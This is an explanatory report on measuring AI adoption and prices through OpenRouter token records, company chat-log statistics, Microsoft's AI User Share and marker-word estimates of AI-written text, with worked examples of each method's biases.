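Estimates of website visits and app downloads miss AI use through an API, an interface that lets software use an AI model without a person at a chat window. Examples include a programmer's coding agent and a program that sorts a company's invoices. API customers pay by the token, so there is a record of the tokens used and the charge for every request. Each AI developer has these records only for its own models. OpenRouter, the service whose data Borri's team used to study job adverts, has them for models from many developers.

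### What OpenRouter's records hold

OpenRouter lets a customer use one account to choose a model for each request, then forwards the request to a company that hosts that model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026. For each anonymous user, model and day, the records list the number of requests, the tokens sent and received, and the cost in dollars. Unlike survey answers, they don't depend on anyone's memory or on what a respondent thinks AI is.

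The records that researchers receive don't include what people wrote. To find out what people used the models for, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), used a sample of about 0.25% of requests. Google's text-classification software read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned it a topic, such as programming or roleplay. OpenRouter samples only customers who agree to it in return for a discount, so companies with confidential documents are probably underrepresented. Based on users' billing addresses, the study found that more than half of use came from outside the United States, but this method would assign all of a multinational's use to one country if it pays from one office.

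Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski think OpenRouter probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. The average account in their data used more than five models, while someone who wants help with a letter needs only one chatbot. Their view is more convincing than that of Aubakirova and colleagues, who describe OpenRouter as representative of how people use language models.

### How a token counts as agentic

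An agent works in a loop, and each turn is a separate request to the model. The model reads its instructions and outputs a tool call, for example to open a file. The customer's software runs the tool and sends the result back, usually along with everything that came before, and the model generates the next step.

Borri's team counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a request whose response ends with a tool call. In a ten-step task, the first nine responses might each end with a tool call and the tenth with a written answer, so the tokens in the tenth request would not count. The tokens a chatbot used to look up the weather once would count, although few people would call that chatbot an agent.

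The loop also makes token counts grow quickly. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over ten requests the model reads 10,000 tokens, then 11,000, and so on up to 19,000. That adds up to 145,000 tokens, but only 19,000 of them are new.

Providers often store text that a model has already processed and charge less to reuse it, which is called prompt caching. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found that this reused text had grown to between two fifths and half of all tokens on OpenRouter by spring 2026.

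### From 2 trillion tokens a month to 483 trillion

Borri and colleagues published OpenRouter's monthly totals from January 2025. These are some of them:

| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| November 2025 | 26.6 | 3.2 | 11.8% |
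| February 2026 | 47.9 | 21.5 | 44.8% |
| May 2026 | 119.9 | 67.5 | 56.3% |
| August 2026 | 379.8 | 268.9 | 70.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

The first agentic tokens in the data date from 18 January 2025, so the January share reflects only two weeks of them. The agentic share almost halved between May and June 2025, while total traffic fell by only 2%. Interest in agents probably did not collapse that month. A few large customers or one popular application could have caused the drop, so month-to-month changes in this data are a poor guide to the economy.

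The share rose every month after the release of Claude Code 2.0 at the end of September 2025, but the rise was small at first and the biggest jumps came between December and February. The timing is consistent with the release starting the growth, but better models and new applications also arrived in those months.

### Why tokens rose fourteenfold and adoption did not

Between November 2025 and August 2026, monthly token traffic on OpenRouter rose about fourteenfold. Over the same nine months, the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs stayed near 41% in the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The Census Bureau's adoption rate for firms rose by only about two fifths in nearly a year.

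These figures can all be right, because a survey of adoption counts each user once, however much that person uses AI. For example, if 41 people in an office of 100 use AI and each sends ten requests of 1,000 tokens a day, together they use 410,000 tokens a day. If one of them, a programmer, then switches to an agent that makes 110 requests a day of 48,000 tokens each, the office uses almost 5.7 million tokens a day, about fourteen times as many, while its adoption rate is still 41%.

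The 48,000 in that example is close to the real average for agent tasks. OpenRouter uses software to label a sample of about 0.1% of requests by type of task. According to Borri and colleagues, requests for agent tasks between June and October 2026 averaged 48,282 tokens and coding requests averaged 61,007, compared with 9,477 for everything else. Agent and coding requests each made up about a third of the sampled tokens, but these figures imply that together they were only about a quarter of requests.

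#### More tokens per request, or more requests

Agentic tokens account for about three quarters of the growth in traffic between November and August. Non-agentic tokens also rose almost fivefold, from 23.4 trillion to 111 trillion.

The change in the mix of tasks explains only part of the growth in traffic. With the 2026 mix, the average request was about 21,000 tokens long. Even if nobody had used OpenRouter for agents or coding in November 2025, and the average had been 9,477 tokens, the change in mix would have made requests only a little over twice as long. Traffic would still have had to grow more than sixfold through more requests or longer requests within each type of task. More requests need not mean more users or more tasks, because an agent sends a new request at every step.

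OpenRouter's records include the numbers of users and requests as well as tokens, so a researcher with access could split token growth into growth in users, requests per user and tokens per request. That split would be far more useful than the total for tracking AI diffusion.

#### Growth of OpenRouter itself

Traffic on OpenRouter can also grow because customers who used to buy directly from an AI developer start buying through OpenRouter. To detect that, an analyst would have to compare OpenRouter's traffic with the total number of tokens processed worldwide, which nobody publishes.

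The usual estimate of OpenRouter's share of world token traffic is 2%. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski compared OpenRouter's volume in May 2026, about 100 trillion tokens a month, with a world total of roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), which gives a share of 1.4% to 2%. They estimated the total from Google's disclosure that it processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, allowing for other large providers. The estimate depends heavily on one company's announcement, and companies may not count tokens in the same way.

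Borri and colleagues repeated the figure of 2% for OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens in November 2026, although OpenRouter's traffic had quadrupled between May and September. If the share had stayed at 2%, the world would have processed about 24 quadrillion tokens in September, roughly four times as many as in May.

OpenRouter's total traffic grew about 23-fold in the year to September 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page listing the research organisation's publications, reports a November 2026 estimate that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales and the performance of each chip. The comparison is rough, because chips can stand idle, smaller models need less computing and cached text needs very little. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that OpenRouter's share of the world's traffic has grown.

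The most plausible account combines all of these. A fairly small group of developers began running agents that consume huge numbers of tokens, and OpenRouter gained business from them. The series is good evidence that such customers are using AI much more intensively, but not that more people have started using it.

#### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download and run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models closed and sell access. Borri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 between the weekly growth of agentic tokens on open-weight models and on closed ones. If agents' use of closed models jumps one week, an analyst can therefore infer almost nothing about their use of open-weight models that week.

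If a general rise in demand for agents drove the weekly changes, both groups should have tended to jump in the same weeks. The low correlation suggests that events affecting particular models, such as releases and price cuts, matter more. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models on OpenRouter spiked around major releases and then kept most of its gains. However, the correlation covers only weekly growth, so both groups could grow enormously over a year even if their weekly changes were unrelated.

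An analyst who watched only one group could therefore mistake a new model's success for a surge in agent use. Total token traffic doesn't show when customers switch from a closed model to an open-weight one.

### How to measure the price of AI

Token counts come with prices, and a fall in price might show where use will grow next. The three common ways to measure that fall give very different answers.

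#### List price

Companies publish prices per million tokens, usually with one rate for text the model reads and a higher rate for text it writes. Analysts often combine the two into a weighted average. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gave the reading rate three times the weight of the writing rate, so a model priced at $1 for reading and $5 for writing has a blended price of $2.

Zhu recovered 21,024 prices, mostly from archived web pages, and found that companies seldom change a model's price once it is on sale. When the same models were tracked from month to month, list prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. By contrast, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price in its dataset dropped from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Such a median can fall because developers release many small, cheap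 models, whether or not anyone uses them. Prices in that dataset ranged from $0.01 to $150, so the result depends heavily on which models are included.

#### Price for a fixed benchmark score

To measure the price of a given ability, analysts choose a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. In an early example, a16z used the score of GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. Three years later, a model with the same score cost $0.06 per million tokens.

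Price per token can mislead because newer "reasoning" models often write out long workings before they answer. A model that charges half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much per answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete the benchmark.

Zhu used another method, known as a hedonic index, which statisticians have long applied to computers. It compares all the models on sale instead of only the cheapest. Zhu first combined 4,605 scores from many benchmarks into one capability estimate per model, and then fitted this equation:

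log *p* = *a* + *b* × *θ* + *d* + *e*

*p* is a model's list price in a given month, *θ* (theta) is its capability, *b* is how much more buyers pay for extra capability, *d* is a separate number for each month, *a* is a constant and *e* is the unexplained part. If *d* falls from one month to the next, a model of the same capability has become cheaper. When a new model has higher capability than an older one at the same price, *d* falls even though no company has cut a price.

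#### Price paid

The third measure divides what customers spent by the tokens they used. It includes discounts for caching, large orders and private contracts, which list prices leave out. It also changes when customers switch models. OpenRouter's records allow this calculation.

### When the measures move in opposite directions

Suppose that last year every customer used a model called Standard. This year its maker raises the price, but customers have moved to two new models. The names and numbers are invented.

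| Model | Benchmark score | Price per million tokens, last year | Price per million tokens, this year | Share of tokens, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | $4 | $5 | 0% |
| Mini | 60% | Not on sale | $0.50 | 50% |
| Top | 85% | Not on sale | $10 | 50% |

The list price of Standard, the only model on sale in both years, rose by 25%. The price of a 60% score fell by 88%, from $4 to $0.50. The average price that customers paid rose by 31%, from $4 to $5.25, because half of their tokens now go to the expensive model.

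If half of all tokens are cached and cost a tenth of the usual rate, the average price paid is about $2.89, which is 28% lower than last year instead of higher. List prices alone would not show this decline.

Zhu found a similar pattern on OpenRouter in 2025, using 56 models with usage data. List prices of the same models rose at an annual rate of about 27%, while the price at constant capability fell at an annual rate of about 86%. The sample is small and covers only one marketplace, but it shows that price measures based on the same models can move in opposite directions.

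### How fast prices are falling

| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | From 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
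| Zhu | List price per token of the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

Epoch AI's estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The estimate replaces an earlier one from Epoch AI, in which prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from a difficult multiple-choice science test. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 a question.

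Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A forecast that applied the early rate to an ability already on sale for two years would greatly overstate how far its price would fall.

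Zhu's figures are much lower, partly because the fixed-score estimates follow the cheapest models, while Zhu averages across the whole market. Epoch AI and Gundlach's team also measure the cost of answering questions, while Zhu's main index measures the cost of a token. Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task too, but could not tell whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level of performance.

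In Zhu's main estimate, the whole decline happened in 2025, with no further fall from January to July 2026. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data. GPT-5.6 Luna came out at about the time Zhu's data end, so the decline may already have resumed.

Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in price. If test questions leak into a model's training data, a cheap new model can match an older one's score without being as capable. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and could run one of the tests for leakage on nine of them. Six showed signs consistent with leakage. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from about 40% to 29%, with a margin of error wide enough to include no fall. Web-traffic estimates can likewise rank websites correctly but get the size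 of a change wrong.

The 13-fold figure is therefore a reasonable guide for customers who are satisfied with last year's abilities, judge them by benchmark scores and will switch to the cheapest model. Costs have instead risen for customers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

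### What a fall in price may signal

#### Coming adoption

Lower prices make more uses of AI worthwhile. A company with 10,000 questions as hard as those in Roodman and Bye's example would have paid about $3,000 for answers in January 2025 and about $4 in mid-2026. Prices are public as soon as an AI company posts them, so they could be an early sign of new uses.

The evidence that falling prices bring in new users is weak. At Roodman's rate, the cost of reaching a fixed score would have fallen almost sevenfold between November 2025 and August 2026, while the share of American workers using AI did not change. Many workers use a free chatbot or one their employer pays for, so they never see a price per token. For them, trust in the answers or knowing what to ask may matter more than cost.

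Cheaper tokens probably affect customers more if they already use AI heavily. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that total spending on AI rises when its price falls, because people find many more uses for it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. OpenRouter's figures look consistent with the argument. According to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, the price paid per agentic token fell while the number of agentic tokens rose by orders of magnitude.

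However, caching alone can produce that pattern. Take the agent that reads 145,000 tokens, of which only 19,000 are new, and suppose that new text costs $2 per million tokens and cached text $0.20. Ignoring what the model writes, the task costs about 6 cents, or $0.44 per million tokens. If the customer had previously sent only single requests with no cached text, the average price would have been $2 per million. Switching to the agent would therefore lower the average price by 78% and greatly increase the token count, even if no company cut its prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski name caching as one of two causes of the fall in price. The other is that providers send agents' requests to cheaper models.

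Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with progress or demand for AI. A company may cut its prices because customers are leaving, or sell at a loss to win customers and raise prices later. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may put list prices far from actual costs. Comparing prices with the number of tokens sold helps rule out weak demand, since customers losing interest would buy fewer tokens. It doesn't distinguish subsidies from better technology, because both lower prices and increase use.

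#### Cheap misuse

Lower prices also reduce the cost of using AI for fraud, spam and fake reviews. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to write personalised messages of 500 tokens each, and one recipient in 100,000 loses $500. At $30 per million tokens, the median price in early 2023, finding one victim costs $1,500 in tokens and the scheme loses money. At $0.50, it costs $25 and the scheme can make a profit. If one recipient in 10,000 fell for it, the scheme would have covered its token costs even at the old price, so the price drop would matter much less.

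Price data can help show which kinds of misuse have become affordable, mainly those that need huge volumes of text and earn little from each message, but not whether they are happening. Fraudsters also need phone numbers or email accounts, ways to get past spam filters and somewhere to receive the money, and token prices affect none of these.

Benchmark scores don't reflect whether a model refuses harmful requests. The cheapest model with a given score may refuse to help a fraudster, who may then prefer a more expensive one with weak safeguards. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer pays no API price, and their use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records.

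## Usage records published by AI companies

OpenRouter can count its customers' tokens, but an AI developer also holds the text of its users' conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft analyse samples of that text and publish statistics on the work people do with AI. Microsoft also uses records from Windows computers to estimate the share of each country's population that uses AI. However, each company has data only on its own users, and outsiders cannot see the records.

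### From conversations to statistics

All three companies draw a sample of conversations, use software to sort it by work task and publish each task's share. They take their tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and what people do in them. O\*NET lists 2,040 detailed activities, which it groups into 332 broader ones, such as editing documents.

According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), Anthropic's software converts each conversation and task description into numbers that represent its meaning, then matches the conversation to the nearest task. Anthropic then adds up the tasks by occupation. For *Work at the Frontier*, published in July 2026, OpenAI took a random sample of work-related messages and assigned each to one detailed activity. ChatGPT assigned the activities, using up to nine earlier messages as context, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds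 users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*.

Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train others to use it. A table of goals would therefore differ from a table of actions, even for the same conversations.

The companies also use different units to measure usage. OpenAI counts single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft count conversations. Someone who sends 20 messages in one conversation to perfect a letter would add 20 to OpenAI's count but only one to Anthropic's.

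### Chat logs against a survey

A task's share of chats is not its adoption rate. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, write the number of chats about a task as

*C* = *w* × *a* × *n*

Here *w* is the task's share of all work, *a* is its adoption rate and *n* is the number of chats needed each time the task is done. Suppose report writing is 10% of work, 20% of the people who do it use AI, and each report takes three chats, while translation is 2% of work, with 90% adoption and one chat each time. Report writing then produces more than three times as many chats as translation, although its adoption rate is less than a quarter as high.

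Bick and colleagues run the Real-Time Population Survey, so they could compare the companies' statistics with workers' own answers. In four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET tasks for that person's occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. This table gives the top activity in each source, as a percentage of all AI use in that source:

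| Activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| Editing documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Gathering information | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 | 6.6 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how chats are sorted into O\*NET tasks. O\*NET describes tasks partly by their purpose, which a chat may not reveal. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data for a paper, the right O\*NET task is researching topics in the professor's field. Software without information about the user's job would probably assign the chat to a general data-analysis task, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, chats from lawyers, managers and nurses can all end up under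 editing.

OpenAI's results also suggest that such general tasks are common. TechInformed reports that almost 17% of more than 800,000 messages concerned work from an occupation other than the sender's. Excluding broadly shared activities such as writing and scheduling raises that share to over 40%. Together, these figures imply that nearly three in five messages were too general to belong to any one occupation.

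The survey has the opposite problem, because a manager who uses AI mainly to polish emails can't report it if editing isn't one of the ten tasks on the screen. The survey's 0.1% for editing is therefore no better than OpenAI's 15.1% as an estimate of how much people use AI to edit. Earlier rounds asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, which agrees with OpenAI's data.

The survey's task shares correlate only weakly with each company's, at 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because a single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference in each case. Rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values, are 0.40, 0.57 and 0.35 with the survey, and 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies. Chat logs, like web-traffic estimates, seem better for ranking than for measuring size. Some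 of the gap may also reflect changes in how people used AI, since Microsoft's chats come from September 2024 and the Anthropic release from March 2025.

The sorting problem matters most when researchers turn task shares into scores for occupations. If chats from many professions are sorted under a task that O\*NET lists only for editors, editors will seem to use AI far more than they do. Bick and colleagues think such scores are probably inaccurate, and say the payroll study by Brynjolfsson's team uses them. That study's finding about young workers in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude therefore depends on how Anthropic sorts chats.

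### The same analysis with different companies' data

Even with perfect sorting, there would be a second problem, because a platform's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut found that computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 3.4% of American jobs, accounted for 32.3% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, in February 2026, and 51.7% of use through Anthropic's API. Food preparation and serving accounts for 8.8% of jobs but produced 0.7% of Claude.ai conversations.

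Yin and Ogut tested whether occupations with more AI exposure have lower projected job growth, using the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. To see how much the choice of exposure data matters, they repeated the test with scores from different sources, keeping the projections and method the same. Each source covers a somewhat different set of occupations.

With Claude.ai data from February 2026, each standard deviation of exposure is associated with 0.68 percentage points less projected growth over the decade. If the bureau expects an occupation with average exposure to grow by 3%, growth would be about 2.3% for one that is a standard deviation more exposed. With data from December 2024, each standard deviation is associated with 0.43 percentage points more growth, which would mean about 3.4%.

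| Source of the exposure score | Date of data | Result | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | December 2024 | +43 | No |
| Claude.ai | February 2025 | −8 | No |
| Claude.ai | August 2025 | −12 | No |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | −28 | No |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | −68 | Yes |
| Anthropic's API | February 2026 | +34 | No |
| Microsoft Copilot | September 2024 | −150 | Yes |
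| ChatGPT | 2024 | +174 | Yes |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Early 2026 release | +167 | Yes |

A researcher using the first Claude.ai release would have found no clear link between AI use and projected job growth, while one using the latest release would have found a negative link. Both results rely on the bureau's forecasts, so they show only whether it expects slower growth in the occupations that use Claude most, not how AI has affected jobs.

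Yin and Ogut attribute the instability mainly to changes in who uses each platform. For example, Anthropic released Claude Code in March 2025, and the share of Claude.ai conversations from computer and mathematical occupations rose from 28% in December 2024 to 36% in August 2025. Between the first and last data releases, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

That explanation fits the Claude.ai results poorly. The result moved by only 4 between February and August 2025, when Claude Code launched. It moved by 51 before the launch, and by 40 between November 2025 and February 2026, when there was no major product launch and the ranking of occupations hardly changed.

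A more likely cause is that a few occupations dominate the scores. In the February 2026 data, the occupation with the most conversations is about 17 standard deviations above the average, so small changes in a few occupations can change the overall result. Chance also contributes, since the margin of error on the first result is about 66 either way.

The range from −150 to +174 exaggerates the effect of switching platforms, because the scores measure different things. Claude's scores are shares of conversations, Copilot's are ratings from 0 to 1 of how well AI suits an occupation's work, and ChatGPT's take only five values. The Claude.ai results are more convincing evidence of instability because they all use the same kind of score.

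### What reweighting can repair

Yin and Ogut correct each occupation's score by dividing it by the ratio of the occupation's share of Claude.ai conversations to its share of jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations have 32.3% of conversations and 3.4% of jobs, so their scores are divided by 9.5. Food preparation has a ratio of 0.08, so its scores grow about twelvefold.

They applied this reweighting to a score that Anthropic's economists had built by combining Claude conversation shares with estimates of what AI can do. In the test on projected growth, the original score gave −70 and the reweighted one −38, so about 45% of the link between the score and growth came from which occupations use Claude. In a separate test on 13.1 million census survey records from 2015 to 2024, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 0.14 percentage point fall in employment after 2022. Reweighting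 reduced that to 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. The same correction cut the estimate from Copilot by 42%, less than for Anthropic's score, which makes sense because Copilot's users more closely resemble the workforce.

Reweighting can't correct the results that range from +43 to −68, because those scores consist only of conversation shares. Dividing a 32.3% share by 9.5 gives 3.4%, which is the occupation's share of jobs and contains no information about AI.

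Reweighting by occupation also can't correct for which tasks people within an occupation bring to the platform. If the accountants who use Claude are mostly those who write code, the reweighted data still mostly describe accountants who write code. Yin and Ogut propose that the true effect lies between −70 and −38. That works only if this second bias pushes in the same direction as the first, which nobody can check with published data.

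The most exposed occupations in the reweighted ranking are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. In the original ranking, they were statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. The new top three are all very large occupations, so the reweighted score may partly reflect how many people do a job rather than how much of it AI could do.

### Microsoft's AI User Share

Chat logs contain no non-users, so they can't give an adoption rate. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, tried to supply the missing denominator with diagnostic records from Windows computers, which show visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Their *AI User Share* estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in each of 147 economies. The calculation has several steps:

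- It takes the share of Microsoft's users who use AI, leaving out anyone who spent less than 90 minutes on the computer that month.
- Where unusually few people agree to share diagnostic data, it blends the country's figure with the world average. If the average opt-in rate is 60% and a country's is 30%, each figure gets half the weight.
- It multiplies the result by a score for access to computers, which runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest per person to 1 in those with the most.
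- It estimates phone users by multiplying the computer figure by the ratio of phone to computer web traffic in that country.
- It adds the computer and phone figures and subtracts an estimate of the people who appear in both.

Suppose 30% of a country's Microsoft users use AI and its access score is 0.6. The computer figure is 30% times 0.6, or 18%. If phones and computers carry equal web traffic, the phone figure is also 18%. Microsoft assumes that AI use on one device is independent of AI use on the other, so the overlap is 18% of 18%, or about 3%. Adding the two figures and subtracting the overlap gives an AI User Share of about 33%.

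People who use AI on a computer are surely more likely to use it on a phone as well. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If half of the computer users in the example also used AI on a phone, the true share would be 27%, and if all of them did, it would be 18%.

The study, published in November 2025, put the world average for AI use at 15%. The United Arab Emirates (59.4%) and Singapore (58.6%) were far ahead of Norway (45.3%), while the United States was 23rd with 26.3%. South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa were below 13%. AI use rose closely with national income (rank correlation 0.83), partly because the study's formula multiplies by access to computers, which is higher in richer countries.

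In countries where most people have only a phone, Microsoft's estimates of AI use start from the minority with a Windows computer, who are probably richer and more likely to use AI, and assume that phone users resemble them. The minimum access score of 0.1 may also raise estimates for the poorest countries. The estimates are weakest for Russia and Iran, where Microsoft has little data, and for China, where its data is incomplete.

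Microsoft's figure for the United States is less than half the 60.8% adoption rate on Harvard University's tracker for August 2026. The gap may partly reflect more than a year of growth between the two, as Microsoft's data go back to late 2024, but Microsoft's method may also miss people who use AI only on a work system or a Mac. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the percentages, although the opt-in adjustment moves some European countries' figures towards the world average and could change their order.

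### What outsiders cannot check

Companies decide what to publish, in how much detail and when. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), released in October, covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which should let researchers follow changes in one country over time, but it describes consumers' use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first large studies left out employers' accounts, and both companies published figures on business customers only later. Google has sorted Gemini conversations into tasks but has not released the task-level data, so Bick and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison.

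Outsiders can repeat calculations from the published tables but can't read the conversations, so they can't tell how often the classification software assigned a conversation to the wrong task. They would also struggle to tell whether a change in the figures came from the software or from what people do. Privacy is a good reason to keep conversations secret, though a company could let independent researchers check a sample under strict conditions.

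Companies also choose which users to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. They report that 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are probably enthusiastic about AI, and all three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it.

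Users can give researchers some of the data that companies withhold. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with chat logs donated by ChatGPT users. Donated logs come with the user's consent, and researchers can ask donors their occupation, which would help with the sorting problem. People willing to donate their conversations may still differ from those who aren't, especially if the conversations are embarrassing or concern confidential work.

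## Signs of AI in published text and code

Outsiders can't read the conversations that AI companies analyse, but anyone can read scientific papers, press releases and open-source code. These are dated and go back to before ChatGPT. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so researchers can estimate how much of this text people produced with AI, whichever company's model they used and whether or not they admit it.

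### How to estimate the AI share

The usual method doesn't judge any single document. It treats a large body of text as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimates the AI share, called α (alpha). Suppose a marker word such as "delves" appears in 0.5% of documents that people write and 10% of those that AI writes. If it appears in 2.4% of the documents under study, then

α = (observed − human) / (AI − human) = (2.4 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5) = 20%

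In 1,000 documents, 4 of the 800 written by people and 20 of the 200 written by AI would contain the word, for a total of 24, or 2.4%.

One word is a thin basis for an estimate, so researchers use many. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers. They took human word frequencies from old reviews. For the AI frequencies, they gave a language model the papers and had it write reviews of its own. They then chose the α that gives the highest value of

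*L*(α) = sum of log[(1 − α) × *P* + α × *Q*]

*P* is the probability of a document's words if a person wrote it, *Q* is the probability if AI did, and the sum covers every document. With a single marker word, this gives the same 20% as the simpler formula.

Later studies apply the formula to sentences. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the error in earlier tests was below 3.5% and that proofreading with AI raised the estimate only slightly. The estimate therefore mostly measures text that AI drafted or heavily rewrote.

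### Why the estimate drifts

The marker word's frequency can change in both AI and human writing. If newer models use it in only 5% of documents, the same observed frequency of 2.4% implies an AI share of (2.4 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5), or 42%. An analyst who still assumed 10% would report 20%. If people instead pick up the word from AI and start using it in 1.4% of their own documents, the true share is only about 12%.

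The choice of AI samples makes a large difference to the results. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 that put the AI share at 35% and 18%, because they used different models and prompts to produce their samples. Human habits are also changing. Some people have begun to talk like chatbots, while others avoid words that have become known as signs of AI.

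Researchers also reuse existing reference data. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) estimates AI use in papers and peer reviews using word frequencies from computer-science abstracts published before November 2023. Those frequencies are old, and peer reviews are written in a different style from abstracts.

### Complaints, press releases and job adverts

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four kinds of text from January 2022 to September 2024, including job adverts and consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The results for job adverts show whether employers write with AI, not whether they want staff with AI skills.

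| Type of text | Size of collection | Early estimate of AI share | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 687,241 | 1.5%, before ChatGPT | 17.7%, August 2024 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 537,413 on three services | 2–3%, before ChatGPT | 23.8%, September 2024 |
| LinkedIn job adverts from small firms | 304.3 million from all firms | 0–2%, before ChatGPT | 5–10%, October 2023 |
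| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | 3.1%, early 2023 | 13.7%, third quarter of 2024 |

Estimates for text from before ChatGPT should be close to zero, so they show the rough size of the method's error. The later figures for complaints and press releases are far above that level. For LinkedIn adverts from firms of all sizes, the estimate reached only 3 to 4%, and a good part of that could be error.

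AI use rose steeply in 2023 and then seemed to level off. Newswire's share was 24.3% in December 2023 and slightly lower nine months later. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use AI may already have been using it, or that newer models may write more like people. If newer models do write more like people, AI use could have grown a lot without being detected. In the marker-word example, the true share could rise from 20% to 42% while an analyst with old reference data saw no change.

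Complaints from areas with fewer graduates had a slightly higher AI share than those from areas with more, at 19.9% against 17.4%, although new technology usually spreads first among people with more education. A survey would struggle to find this difference, because few respondents would ever have complained to the regulator. The result describes areas, though, so it doesn't show that the less educated people in them were the ones using AI.

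### Biomedical papers

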